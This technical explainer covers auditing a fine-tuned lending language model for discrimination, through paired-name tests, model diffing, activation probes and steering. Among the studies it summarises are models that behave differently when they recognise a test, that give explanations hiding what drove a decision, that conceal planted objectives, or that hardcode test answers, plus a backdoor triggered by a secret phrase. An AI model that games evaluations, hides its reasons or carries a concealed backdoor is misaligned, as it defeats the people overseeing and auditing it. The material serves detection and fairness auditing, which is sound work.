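The approval rate is 416/1,500, or 27.7%, under group A names and 394/1,500, or 26.3%, under group B names. The gap is 1.5 points. It comes entirely from the 58 pairs in which the decision flipped, and McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only those. If names had no systematic effect, each flipped pair would be equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a coin, and about 29 would go each way. The test statistic is

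χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|40 − 18| − 1)² / 58 = 7.6,

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Chance alone would produce a value this large in about 0.6% of tests (p ≈ 0.006).

The same gap would be unremarkable without pairing. Suppose the auditor had sent 1,500 files under group A names and 1,500 different files under group B names, with the same approval rates. The standard error of the gap would be

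√(2 × 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The gap is smaller than one standard error (p ≈ 0.37), so differences between the files could easily explain it. The auditor would need about 14,000 applications per group to detect a gap of this size reliably.

The 1.5-point figure describes the auditor's files. Fewer real applicants are close to the cut-off, so names would probably matter less among them and may account for only a small part of the 8-point gap in the lender's records. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had put five pairs of names on each of 300 files, one unusual file could produce five flips. Gao and colleagues used each job posting four times, so they also calculated the margin of error by treating each posting, rather than each pair, as one observation.

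### What tests of loans and jobs have found

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the first such study of mortgage decisions by language models, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US applications, combining two stated races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for a Black applicant than for an otherwise identical White one. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points had the same effect. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

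Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the difference in interest rates to 0.14 points. Cook and Kazinnik tested open models from the same summer and found higher interest rates for Black applicants with low credit scores. They were concerned that an instruction to avoid bias might only mask it.

Newer models often favour Black names instead. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models to screen applicants for real entry-level jobs, using 24,024 pairs of profiles per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, with 953 flips in their favour and 443 against. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points,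 while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80.

The study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't establish when or why the change happened. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias overshot and then moved towards neutrality. Even so, results do not carry over between versions, so a lender that replaces its base model needs a new test. Two models in Meta's Llama family, released four months apart, favoured Black names by 3.01 and 0.16 points.

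The differences in credit decisions are now mostly small. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The application had 32 versions with identical finances, covering every combination of sex, race, age group, citizenship and education, with two options for each. On average, women scored 0.53 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White ones.

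Testing every combination also allows comparisons that testing race and sex separately would miss. White men without degrees had the lowest average rating, 2.94 points below Black women with degrees. About half of that difference comes from education, which is not a protected characteristic. A one-point difference in rating changes the decision only for applicants who are almost exactly at the cut-off.

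Lukk proposes that test format explains why studies of the same models have sometimes reached opposite conclusions. In tests of 14 models on requests for charitable aid, minority applicants got slightly higher ratings when the models assessed them one at a time, but some groups ranked lower when the models compared several applicants.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also occurs in lending, hiring and medical triage. They put 40 names on 12 files in each field and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants. They did not find the reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

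Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference was within the margin of error. A test that ranks applicants side by side must therefore put each group in every position equally often. The example lender scores applicants one at a time, so its auditor should do the same.

### Searching for factors nobody has listed

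An auditor who tests only race and sex may miss other features that affect a model's decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for such features. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, a program writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it, and applies McNemar's test to the decisions that differ between versions. Finally, the search discards any feature that the tested model cites in its reasoning for more than 30% of those differing decisions, because the aim is to find unstated influences.

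The researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The table gives the hidden influences they found.

| Feature | Models affected | Effect on approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points in favour of women |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points in favour of minorities |
| Religion | 1 | 3.7 points in favour of minority religions |
| Proficiency in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points in favour of proficient applicants |
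| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points in favour of formal applications |

Language and tone could each be a proxy for national origin, though neither is a protected characteristic. An auditor working from a fixed list of protected groups would not have tested them.

The last step of the search is a drawback for a discrimination audit because it discards attributes that a model mentions too often. A model that openly cites religion as a reason to refuse a loan discriminates just as much as one that conceals that reason. The search discarded religion for the other six models at this step, and even a statement that religion was irrelevant counted as a mention. An auditor should keep these cases and examine them separately.

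To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret instructions to favour or penalise particular features. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases (85%) and got the direction right each time. The method cannot find a bias if the first model never suggests the relevant feature. It also depends on edits that change only one thing, and a quality check rejected 42% of the suggested features because the edits changed too much else.

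### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

The religion effect occurred in Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, whose explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. In one pair, the model's explanation was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was too serious to overcome. When the file listed a different religion, its explanation was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so an auditor can see the problem only by comparing the two.

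In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report that in one hiring setting, Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female candidates 10–11 percentage points more often than to White and male candidates. They read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped, and none of it mentioned race or sex. If a lender's model gives reasons for its refusals, an auditor should not treat the absence of race from those reasons as evidence that race had no effect.

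### Realistic files and models that recognise a test

Simple tests can miss a bias that appears in use. Karvonen and Marks first gave models a résumé, a name and an instruction not to discriminate. The gap was no more than about 2 points for any of the four open models they tested this way. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points.

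The details interacted in ways that would have been hard to predict. Three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Auditors therefore still need to test a model whose prompt includes an instruction like the one that worked for Bowen and colleagues in 2024. The example lender's auditor should use the exact template, instructions and settings that the lender uses for real applications.

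A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the measured bias fell greatly when a sentence was added to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. In Lukk's study, models had to divide $10,000 among applicants. The amounts they gave to applicants of different races differed by $36 when the requests were otherwise identical, and by $121 when other differences between the requests disguised the test.

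Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually recognise a paired test when the applications appear in one list and differ only in the name. The models ranked four such applications equal every time and, when asked afterwards what the request was for, described it as a test of bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that they were suppressing a racial preference. Equal ranks are a sensible answer for otherwise identical applications, so this kind of test provides little evidence for or against discrimination.

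The models gave the same description for only 2% of disguised lists, in which the names were spread over files of different quality, and never for single applications. However, recognition is hard to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models several possible purposes to choose from, they chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised lists, but also for 74% of lists that contained no comparison between groups. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that detects recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

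The example lender's model may be unable to answer such a question, because it was fine-tuned only to produce default probabilities. The auditor can reduce the risk by submitting ordinary-looking applications one at a time, since neither version of a file shows that the other exists.

### Controls and the limits of detection

Any change to the text will flip some decisions. The auditor can measure this effect by replacing each name with another from the same group. If 35 decisions at the example lender flipped in such a test, 18 one way and 17 the other, the model would be sensitive to names in general, but that sensitivity would not explain the 40–18 split between groups.

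*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this control matters. The study tested a Microsoft model that scores from 0 to 1 how well an advertisement matches a search. For a small-loan advertisement, searches that mentioned "Black people" scored 0.255 higher than those that mentioned "White people". When "African Americans" replaced "Black people", the difference was only 0.047, so most of the apparent effect of race came from the choice of words.

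If a model's answers vary at random, the auditor can also submit identical files repeatedly and compare the gap between groups with this background variation. The two must be measured in the same way. An earlier draft by Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. Six random numbers are on average spread 2.25 times as widely as two, so chance explained almost all of the ratio of about 2.4 that they took for substantial bias.

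Even a careful design can accidentally give the groups different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran an extra test with reworded instructions, their schedule paired Black names with weaker applications more often, and those names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The difference shrank to 0.01 when they compared scores on the same applications. An auditor should check the balance in every part of the data, including subsets added later.

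Testing many signals raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor made 36 independent comparisons and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 84%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The example lender's result of p ≈ 0.006 is convincing if the auditor tested only names, but it would narrowly miss the corrected threshold of 0.005 if the auditor tested ten signals. The auditor should therefore list the tests in advance and report them all.

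A result of "no difference" means little unless the auditor also states how small a difference the test could have found. For a paired test, the smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection is roughly

2.8 × √(share of pairs that flip / number of pairs).

With 1,500 pairs at the example lender, of which 3.9% flip, this is 1.4 points.

Auditors can check how small a disparity their test can detect by planting disparities of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with rankings of patients. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish planted differences of 0.10 or less from zero. In lending, they could rule out only large effects on rankings, though their test of ratings was more sensitive.

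Altering the results in this way checks the statistics but not whether the model detects the signal. Arcuschin and colleagues' secret instructions test the whole procedure, but a model fine-tuned to output a single number may not follow them. In that case, the lender could train a deliberately biased adapter for the auditor to test alongside the real one, ideally without saying which is which.

### Why the fine-tuned model needs its own test

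Most of these studies tested general models with a prompt. Tripathy and Buckmann did this with simulated mortgage decisions and found equal approval rates for typically Black and White names. The example lender fine-tuned its model on thousands of loans, so the model's answers may differ from a general model's in either direction.

Fine-tuning made a model much less sensitive to irrelevant details in one medical study. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. They then added one detail to each case, such as the family's lack of insurance or need for an interpreter. In the prompt, they instructed both the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fine-tuned version to ignore such details. The added detail changed the answer in 16.02% of tests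 for the base model and 5.27% for the fine-tuned version, which they had trained with a form of LoRA on cases labelled with nurses' decisions.

A lower rate of change doesn't guarantee fairness, since the remaining changes might all harm the same group. An auditor also can't assume that other fine-tuned models improve in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested an advertising model that Microsoft had fine-tuned from Qwen-7B. It scored loan advertisements slightly higher for searches that mentioned women than for those that mentioned men, while OpenAI's general model GPT-4o clearly favoured men on the same advertisements. The two have different base models, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of the difference, but an auditor who tested only GPT-4o would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Microsoft's model.

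### What paired applications cannot detect

A model can pass every paired test and still have a disparate impact. In the earlier example of two districts, the 8-point gap came entirely from where applicants lived. If the auditor changes only the name, the district stays the same, so the measured effect is zero. Cook and Kazinnik call a model unbiased if it gives identical answers for identical financial details, but note that such a model may still be unfair.

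A single line in a résumé can act as a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The institutions may also differ in prestige, so the result doesn't prove that the models reacted to race.

An auditor can test a suspected proxy by changing it. At the example lender, moving otherwise identical applicants from district 1 to district 2 would lower their approval rate from 64% to 44% if the model relied on the district itself. That result, combined with data on where each group lives, would explain the gap between the groups. The auditor would still need repayment records to judge whether the lender can justify using the district.

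## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model

Paired applications can show that the example lender's model reacts to a name, but not whether the lender's fine-tuning caused the reaction. They also test only the signals on the auditor's list. Comparing the model with its base model, which researchers call model diffing, helps with both problems. The two models have the same design and original training, so if they get the same input and settings, any systematic difference in their answers comes from the fine-tuning. Because the comparison starts from whatever has changed, it can point to a bias that nobody thought to test for.

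Model diffing cannot detect a bias that fine-tuning did not change. If the base model already treated group B worse and the lender's training did not affect this, the comparison will show no difference in how the two models treat group B, but the lender still discriminates. An auditor should therefore use the comparison to find the source of a bias or to decide what to test next, and judge the lender on the fine-tuned model's results.

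### Running the same applications through both models

The simplest comparison requires only black-box access to both models. The auditor submits the 1,500 pairs from the previous section to each model, without the lender's other rules or human reviewers, and subtracts one gap from the other:

effect of fine-tuning = (b₁ − c₁)/n − (b₀ − c₀)/n,

where n is the number of pairs, b and c are the numbers of flipped decisions that favour groups A and B, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the fine-tuned model and the base model. Suppose the fine-tuned model alone produces the same flips as the full system did. The table shows two possible results for the base model.

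| | Flips favouring A | Flips favouring B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 40 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Base model, case 1 | 31 | 34 | −0.2 |
| Base model, case 2 | 38 | 17 | 1.4 |

In case 1, fine-tuning added 1.7 points to the gap. If the two models flip on different pairs, the standard error is roughly the square root of the total number of flips, divided by the number of pairs: √123 / 1,500, or 0.74 points. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.2 to 3.1 points, which excludes zero, so the lender should look for the cause in its own loan data. In case 2, fine-tuning added less than 0.1 points, and the lender may need a different base model.

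The base model needs its own cut-off. Nobody has checked its probabilities against real defaults, so with a 20% cut-off it might approve almost everyone or almost no one. The auditor can instead choose a cut-off at which the base model approves the same share of files as the fine-tuned model, about 27% here.

Some lenders replace the model's word output with a new layer that produces only a probability of default. The base model has no such layer, so the auditor has to either ask it for an answer in words, which makes the comparison less exact, or compare the two models' activations.

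### Searching for differences nobody has listed

An auditor can also ask both models varied questions and have a third model describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected one answer to each prompt from each model. A language model listed the differences for each prompt, a program grouped similar ones, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". They then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They also tried a method that compares how another model's internal features respond to the two sets of answers.

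Both methods worked on a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One hypothesis, that this version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but identified the right model every time it applied. The language-model method also found that the fine-tuned version's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the base model.

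Neither method detected that a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The comparison did find shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

To find out why, Kempf and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model questions such as what to wear to a wedding. It did assume the user was female, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 general prompts were likely to lead it to assume this. The researchers generated 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A set of 513 prompts selected for their relevance to gender gave the same result.

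Judging the answers was part of the difficulty. The language model that checked them classified one answer containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and a nearly identical answer as neutral. An auditor of a lending model avoids this problem, because an approval or a default probability needs no interpretation. The problem with the prompts remains, because a lending model has little occasion to treat applicants differently when it answers general questions. The auditor therefore has to use loan applications that vary in names, dialects, districts and other possible signals.

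### Shifts in output probabilities

An auditor who also sees the models' probabilities can detect changes too small to flip a decision. Suppose the base model gives one of the example lender's files a 30% probability of default under either name, while the fine-tuned model gives it 15% under a group A name and 18% under a group B name. Both of the fine-tuned model's figures are below the 20% cut-off, so the lender approves the file under either name. Converting the probabilities to log-odds lets the auditor compare models with different average scores. On this scale, the gap between the two names is zero for the base model and 0.22 for the fine-tuned one. The auditor can average this gap over all the pairs.

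Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use output probabilities to search without a suspected bias. Their method gives both models the same ordinary web text. At each position in the text, it calculates how much fine-tuning raised the logit of every possible next token:

Δ(v, x) = logit of token v after text x in the fine-tuned model − the same logit in the base model.

It then lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at that position and counts how many lists each token appears on. The first 30 positions of 1,000 texts produce 30,000 lists. Tokens that appear on many of them suggest what the fine-tuning was about, even if the model would never write them in that context.

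The researchers tried the method on a model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The method found tokens related to at least a third of them, and "chocolate" was the eighth most frequent token. The results depended on the choice of text. The method found words for colours when used with text in several languages, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish, and "odds" when used with maths problems, which related to a belief about how to write probabilities.

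These matches were easier to make because the researchers had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only the token "chocolate" would know that something about chocolate had changed, but not what. At the example lender, using web text would probably produce words such as "loan" and "default", which would not show whether the model discriminates. It would make more sense to use loan applications and compare the lists for group A names with those for group B names, although Kocher and colleagues did not test this.

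The method needs the logits of all tokens from both models, but many commercial services reveal only a few of the most likely tokens. The two models must also divide text into tokens the same way. This is rarely a problem with LoRA, which normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged.

Another approach exaggerates the change until it shows up in ordinary answers. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), Talaei, Chinta and colleagues attached a very small adapter to the base model and trained it to imitate the suspect model's output probabilities on 5,000 general prompts. The adapter is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it tends to reproduce the most consistent one more strongly. The researchers planted a preference for owls in one model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. An automated auditor that did not know the subject of the preference found the owl preference in 37%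 of sessions before this treatment and 70% after it, and the Fanta preference in 33% before and 100% after.

The method may not work as well on a lending model. When the researchers used a LoRA adapter instead of their own type of adapter, the detection rate was only 10% for owls and 47% for Fanta. They think their own adapter did better partly because it resembled the way they had planted the preferences. A lender's bias would come from training on loan records, and it might be one of many changes to the model rather than the most consistent one.

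### Differences in activations

With white-box access to both models, an auditor can also compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave each pair of models 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

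δ(j) = average over all samples of [h₁(j) − h₀(j)],

where h₁(j) and h₀(j) are the lists of activations in the fine-tuned model and the base model. They translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what text resulted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

The researchers gave these results to an investigator, a language model that could also ask the two models five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An investigator without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both had more trouble with the details. The investigator with the activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy on 30% of the models, and the one without them did so on 1%.

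The traces depend on narrow training data. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. The traces were also weaker in models fine-tuned for a realistic specialism, and almost absent after general training for chat. *Diff Mining* worked better with mixed data in tests on models that had learned false facts about baking cakes.

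If a lender trains a model only on loan applications, the trace may be strong because the data is narrow. But the auditor would probably learn from it only that the model deals with loans. Averaging also removes anything that depends on the individual applicant, which is what matters in a discrimination audit.

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, compare activations for sentences about particular social groups. Fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations at once, so they describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. They then measure whether sentences about a group are closer to positive statements, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones, such as "This person is unreliable":

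ΔB = B₁ − B₀,

where B is the average closeness to the positive statements minus the average closeness to the negative ones. If ΔB is negative, fine-tuning has moved the group towards the negative statements.

The researchers created models with different amounts of bias by blending one trained on harmful answers with one trained on harmless answers. They compared ΔB with changes in stereotyped or toxic output across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, and found a significant relationship in 15. The correlation reached 0.84 in absolute value after full fine-tuning. It was less reliable after LoRA, and in one test of a small Gemma model it was close to zero. Jeliński and colleagues point out that a shift of this kind is not in itself evidence of discriminatory behaviour. At the example lender, which uses LoRA, a negative ΔB for a religious group would be a reason to run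 paired applications that differ in religion. Measuring ΔB takes about three minutes, so an auditor could screen many groups this way.

Some methods break activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, it is hard to tell whether a feature in the fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning. For example, a feature for postcodes might look new only because the auditor switched from web text to loan applications. One remedy is to train the autoencoder in stages, changing the model and the text separately.

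### Whether access to the weights helps

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much different tools help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. None was discrimination in lending. They trained the models on either demonstrations of a behaviour or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to teach them not to admit it. This gave four models per behaviour, 56 in all.

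An automated investigator, itself a language model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. In that tool, another language model writes varied opening passages, and the target model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

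White-box tools helped only with some models. For models trained on documents and with the weaker concealment method, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger method, they lowered it by more than 3 points. Sometimes a tool produced a useful clue that the investigator did not follow up. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

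An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked four teams of people to find the hidden objective of a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The successful teams had the training data, which the *AuditBench* investigator did not, so their success may owe as much to the data as to the weights. The teams were also made up of people, who could spend hours following up a clue, whereas the investigator had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. Finally, one team's failure on one model is weak evidence about black-box methods in general, especially since the best ones in *AuditBench* require an interface that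 lets the auditor bypass the chat format.

The tested behaviours also differed. A model's habit of flattering everyone is visible in normal conversation, but an objective can influence many answers without appearing in any of them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) describes an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tested it on the same replica of the 2025 experiment's model that Kocher and colleagues used. The model reported 16 of its 52 planted beliefs, but never the objective behind them.

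On *AuditBench*, the same adapter raised the investigator's success rate to 59%. The best earlier white-box tool in that comparison reached 44%, but the best black-box tool reached 58.0%, which is nearly as high as the adapter. The method also takes a lot of work to set up, because the researchers first had to train hundreds of copies of the base model with known behaviours.

The white-box tools in *AuditBench* all examine the fine-tuned model alone, so the results do not show how well model diffing works. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the base model as a reference for seven *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B. They trained each model and its base model further on 200 examples of behaviour related to the one they suspected, limiting how many of the adapter's weights could change. The models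 with the hidden behaviour learned it more readily than the base model, most clearly when 10–20% of those weights could change. When all of them could change, the difference largely disappeared because both models learned the behaviour easily.

A lender's auditor could train both models on examples in which reliable applicants from group B are refused, and see which learns faster. The fine-tuned model might learn any rule about refusals faster, so the auditor would need to repeat the test with group A refused instead. The method requires permission to train the lender's model, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with others in a realistic audit.

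An auditor looking for discrimination has one advantage over the *AuditBench* investigator, who had to guess the behaviour from an almost unlimited range. The auditor already knows that the harm would be a difference in treatment between groups. A vague clue from the activations, such as a feature related to religion, can therefore be enough, because the auditor can use paired applications to test whether religion affects decisions.

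### What to request

The auditor needs the exact version of the base model that the lender fine-tuned. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 0.7% of one release's answers and 13.9% of the other's. An auditor who used the wrong release as the reference would blame the lender's training for changes that the developer had made. Many open models also come in a raw version and a version trained for chat, so the lender should specify which one it used. If the lender fine-tuned the model in several stages, the auditor should ask for a copy from each stage.

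The auditor should ask for the fine-tuned model's adapter as a separate file, or for the full weights if the lender changed them all. The auditor must also be able to run both models, because reading the files alone can miss a change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a hidden rule in copies of a small Gemma model. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the model wrote code that contacted the wrong web address. A language model read a one-page summary of how the weights had changed and flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned copies with the rule, but none of 48 LoRA adapters. When it read a comparison of the base and fine-tuned models' output probabilities on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned copies and 41 of the 48 adapters.

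Bulut also trained harmless versions of the model to learn which changes fine-tuning normally causes. Such versions are useful in any comparison, since fine-tuning has side effects such as the shorter answers that Kempf and colleagues found. An auditor with the example lender's training code and settings can train a few adapters on other loan data and disregard changes that appear in all of them. Disregarding all of these changes would also hide a bias common to all the loan data, so the auditor should still examine any change that involves a protected characteristic or a likely proxy.

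A lender that fine-tuned a commercial model through its developer's service may not have the weights to give the auditor. The auditor can then compare only the two models' outputs, and should do so before the developer withdraws the base model.

Finally, the auditor needs several thousand realistic applications in the lender's own text template, with enough from each group and enough near the cut-off. The lender can supply past applications with identifying details removed, but the model may react to the names, addresses and written explanations that the lender removes. The auditor would have to replace them with invented ones that carry similar signals.

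## Testing whether internal signals of race or sex affect decisions

Model diffing looks for what fine-tuning changed. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the fine-tuned model by itself, including anything it inherited from its base model. The auditor can test whether the model represents a protected characteristic, meaning that its activations differ consistently between groups, and whether that difference affects decisions. A model can carry information about race without using it in its answer, much as US mortgage lenders record applicants' race for official statistics but are not allowed to use it to decide on a loan.

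### Probing the activations

A probe is a small second model that predicts some property from the first model's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its limits. At the example lender, the auditor would run several thousand applications through the model, record the activations h at one layer, and fit

P(group B | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. As in the earlier test for proxies, which predicted the group from the application itself, the auditor calculates the AUC on applications not used to fit the probe. The result shows whether information about the group is still present at a given layer of the model.

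Leaving names out of résumés may not remove information about race or sex. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gave language models résumés without names that included indirect signs such as languages and hobbies, and asked them to identify each person's ethnicity and sex. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for sex.

A probe's score depends heavily on the texts the auditor chooses. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found AUCs of about 1 when every text contained an explicit sign of the characteristic, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The scores were far lower when most texts contained none. If a share q of the texts carries a signal, and the signal is unmistakable, the best possible AUC in their model is

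1 − (1 − q)² / 2.

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one text from each group, that the probe ranks correctly. If a share q of each group's texts carries a signal, neither text does in (1 − q)² of pairs, and the probe ranks half of those pairs wrongly by chance. If 30% of the example lender's applications reveal the applicant's group, even a perfect probe reaches an AUC of only 0.755.

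A small sample makes a weak signal harder to find. Hai and Li calculate that an auditor needs about four times as many texts to detect a signal that occurs half as often. They recommend that a search that finds nothing with fewer texts than needed be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

A probe may accurately predict race from a lending model's activations even if race doesn't affect the model's decisions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained networks on language tasks and then probed them for properties that the tasks did not require. The probes did considerably better than chance even when the property was random noise.

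### The mean difference and steering

Paired applications offer a simpler way to measure the internal signal. For each of N pairs, the auditor records the activations at layer l for the last token of the application, where the model is about to give its answer, and averages the differences:

μ(l) = (1/N) · Σ [h_B(l) − h_A(l)],

where h_A(l) and h_B(l) are the activations for the two versions of the same file, which differ only in the name. The length of μ(l) measures how far apart the two groups are, on average, at that layer.

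To find out whether this difference can affect decisions, the auditor adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model processes an application, then lets the remaining layers run as usual:

h′(l) = h(l) + d · k · μ(l),

where d is +1 to push the application towards group B or −1 to push it towards group A, and k sets the strength. This is called steering. The auditor counts the share of decisions that change, the flip rate. At k = 1, the push is as large as the average effect of swapping the name.

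### Equal approvals and unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann, both at the Bank of England, applied these methods to simulated US mortgage decisions in a preliminary paper. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications with 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer open model that Google had trained to follow instructions.

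The model approved 27.27% of applications under White names and 27.13% under Black names. It approved only the White-name version in 12 pairs and only the Black-name version in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83 in McNemar's test). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 percentage points, by the formula given earlier for paired tests, so the result is good evidence against a large effect of names on these files. The model's margin of preference between approval and denial did not differ significantly by race either.

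The mean difference between the activations rose in length from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers describe this as amplification of the racial signal, but the activations also grew. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to rise, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so the signal was no stronger in relative terms.

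The steering test used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White-name and 31 Black-name applications. It covered every second layer and strengths up to k = 40. At full strength in layers 18 to 24, pushing the 32 approved White-name applications towards the Black average changed almost all of the approvals to denials. Pushing approved Black-name applications towards the White average changed far fewer decisions, and few denials became approvals in either direction.

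This asymmetry indicates that the direction of the push matters, at least at these strengths. If any strong push made the model refuse, the approved applications with Black names should also have flipped to refusals.

Steering in the late layers had little effect, even though the mean difference was longest there. To check whether the late difference was noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. At k = 10, it reversed all 32 approvals, more than layer 24's own difference did. They conclude that the model retains a relevant signal but that its late layers do not use it. However, they used the same k for both differences, and the one from layer 46 is much longer, so adding it was also a larger intervention.

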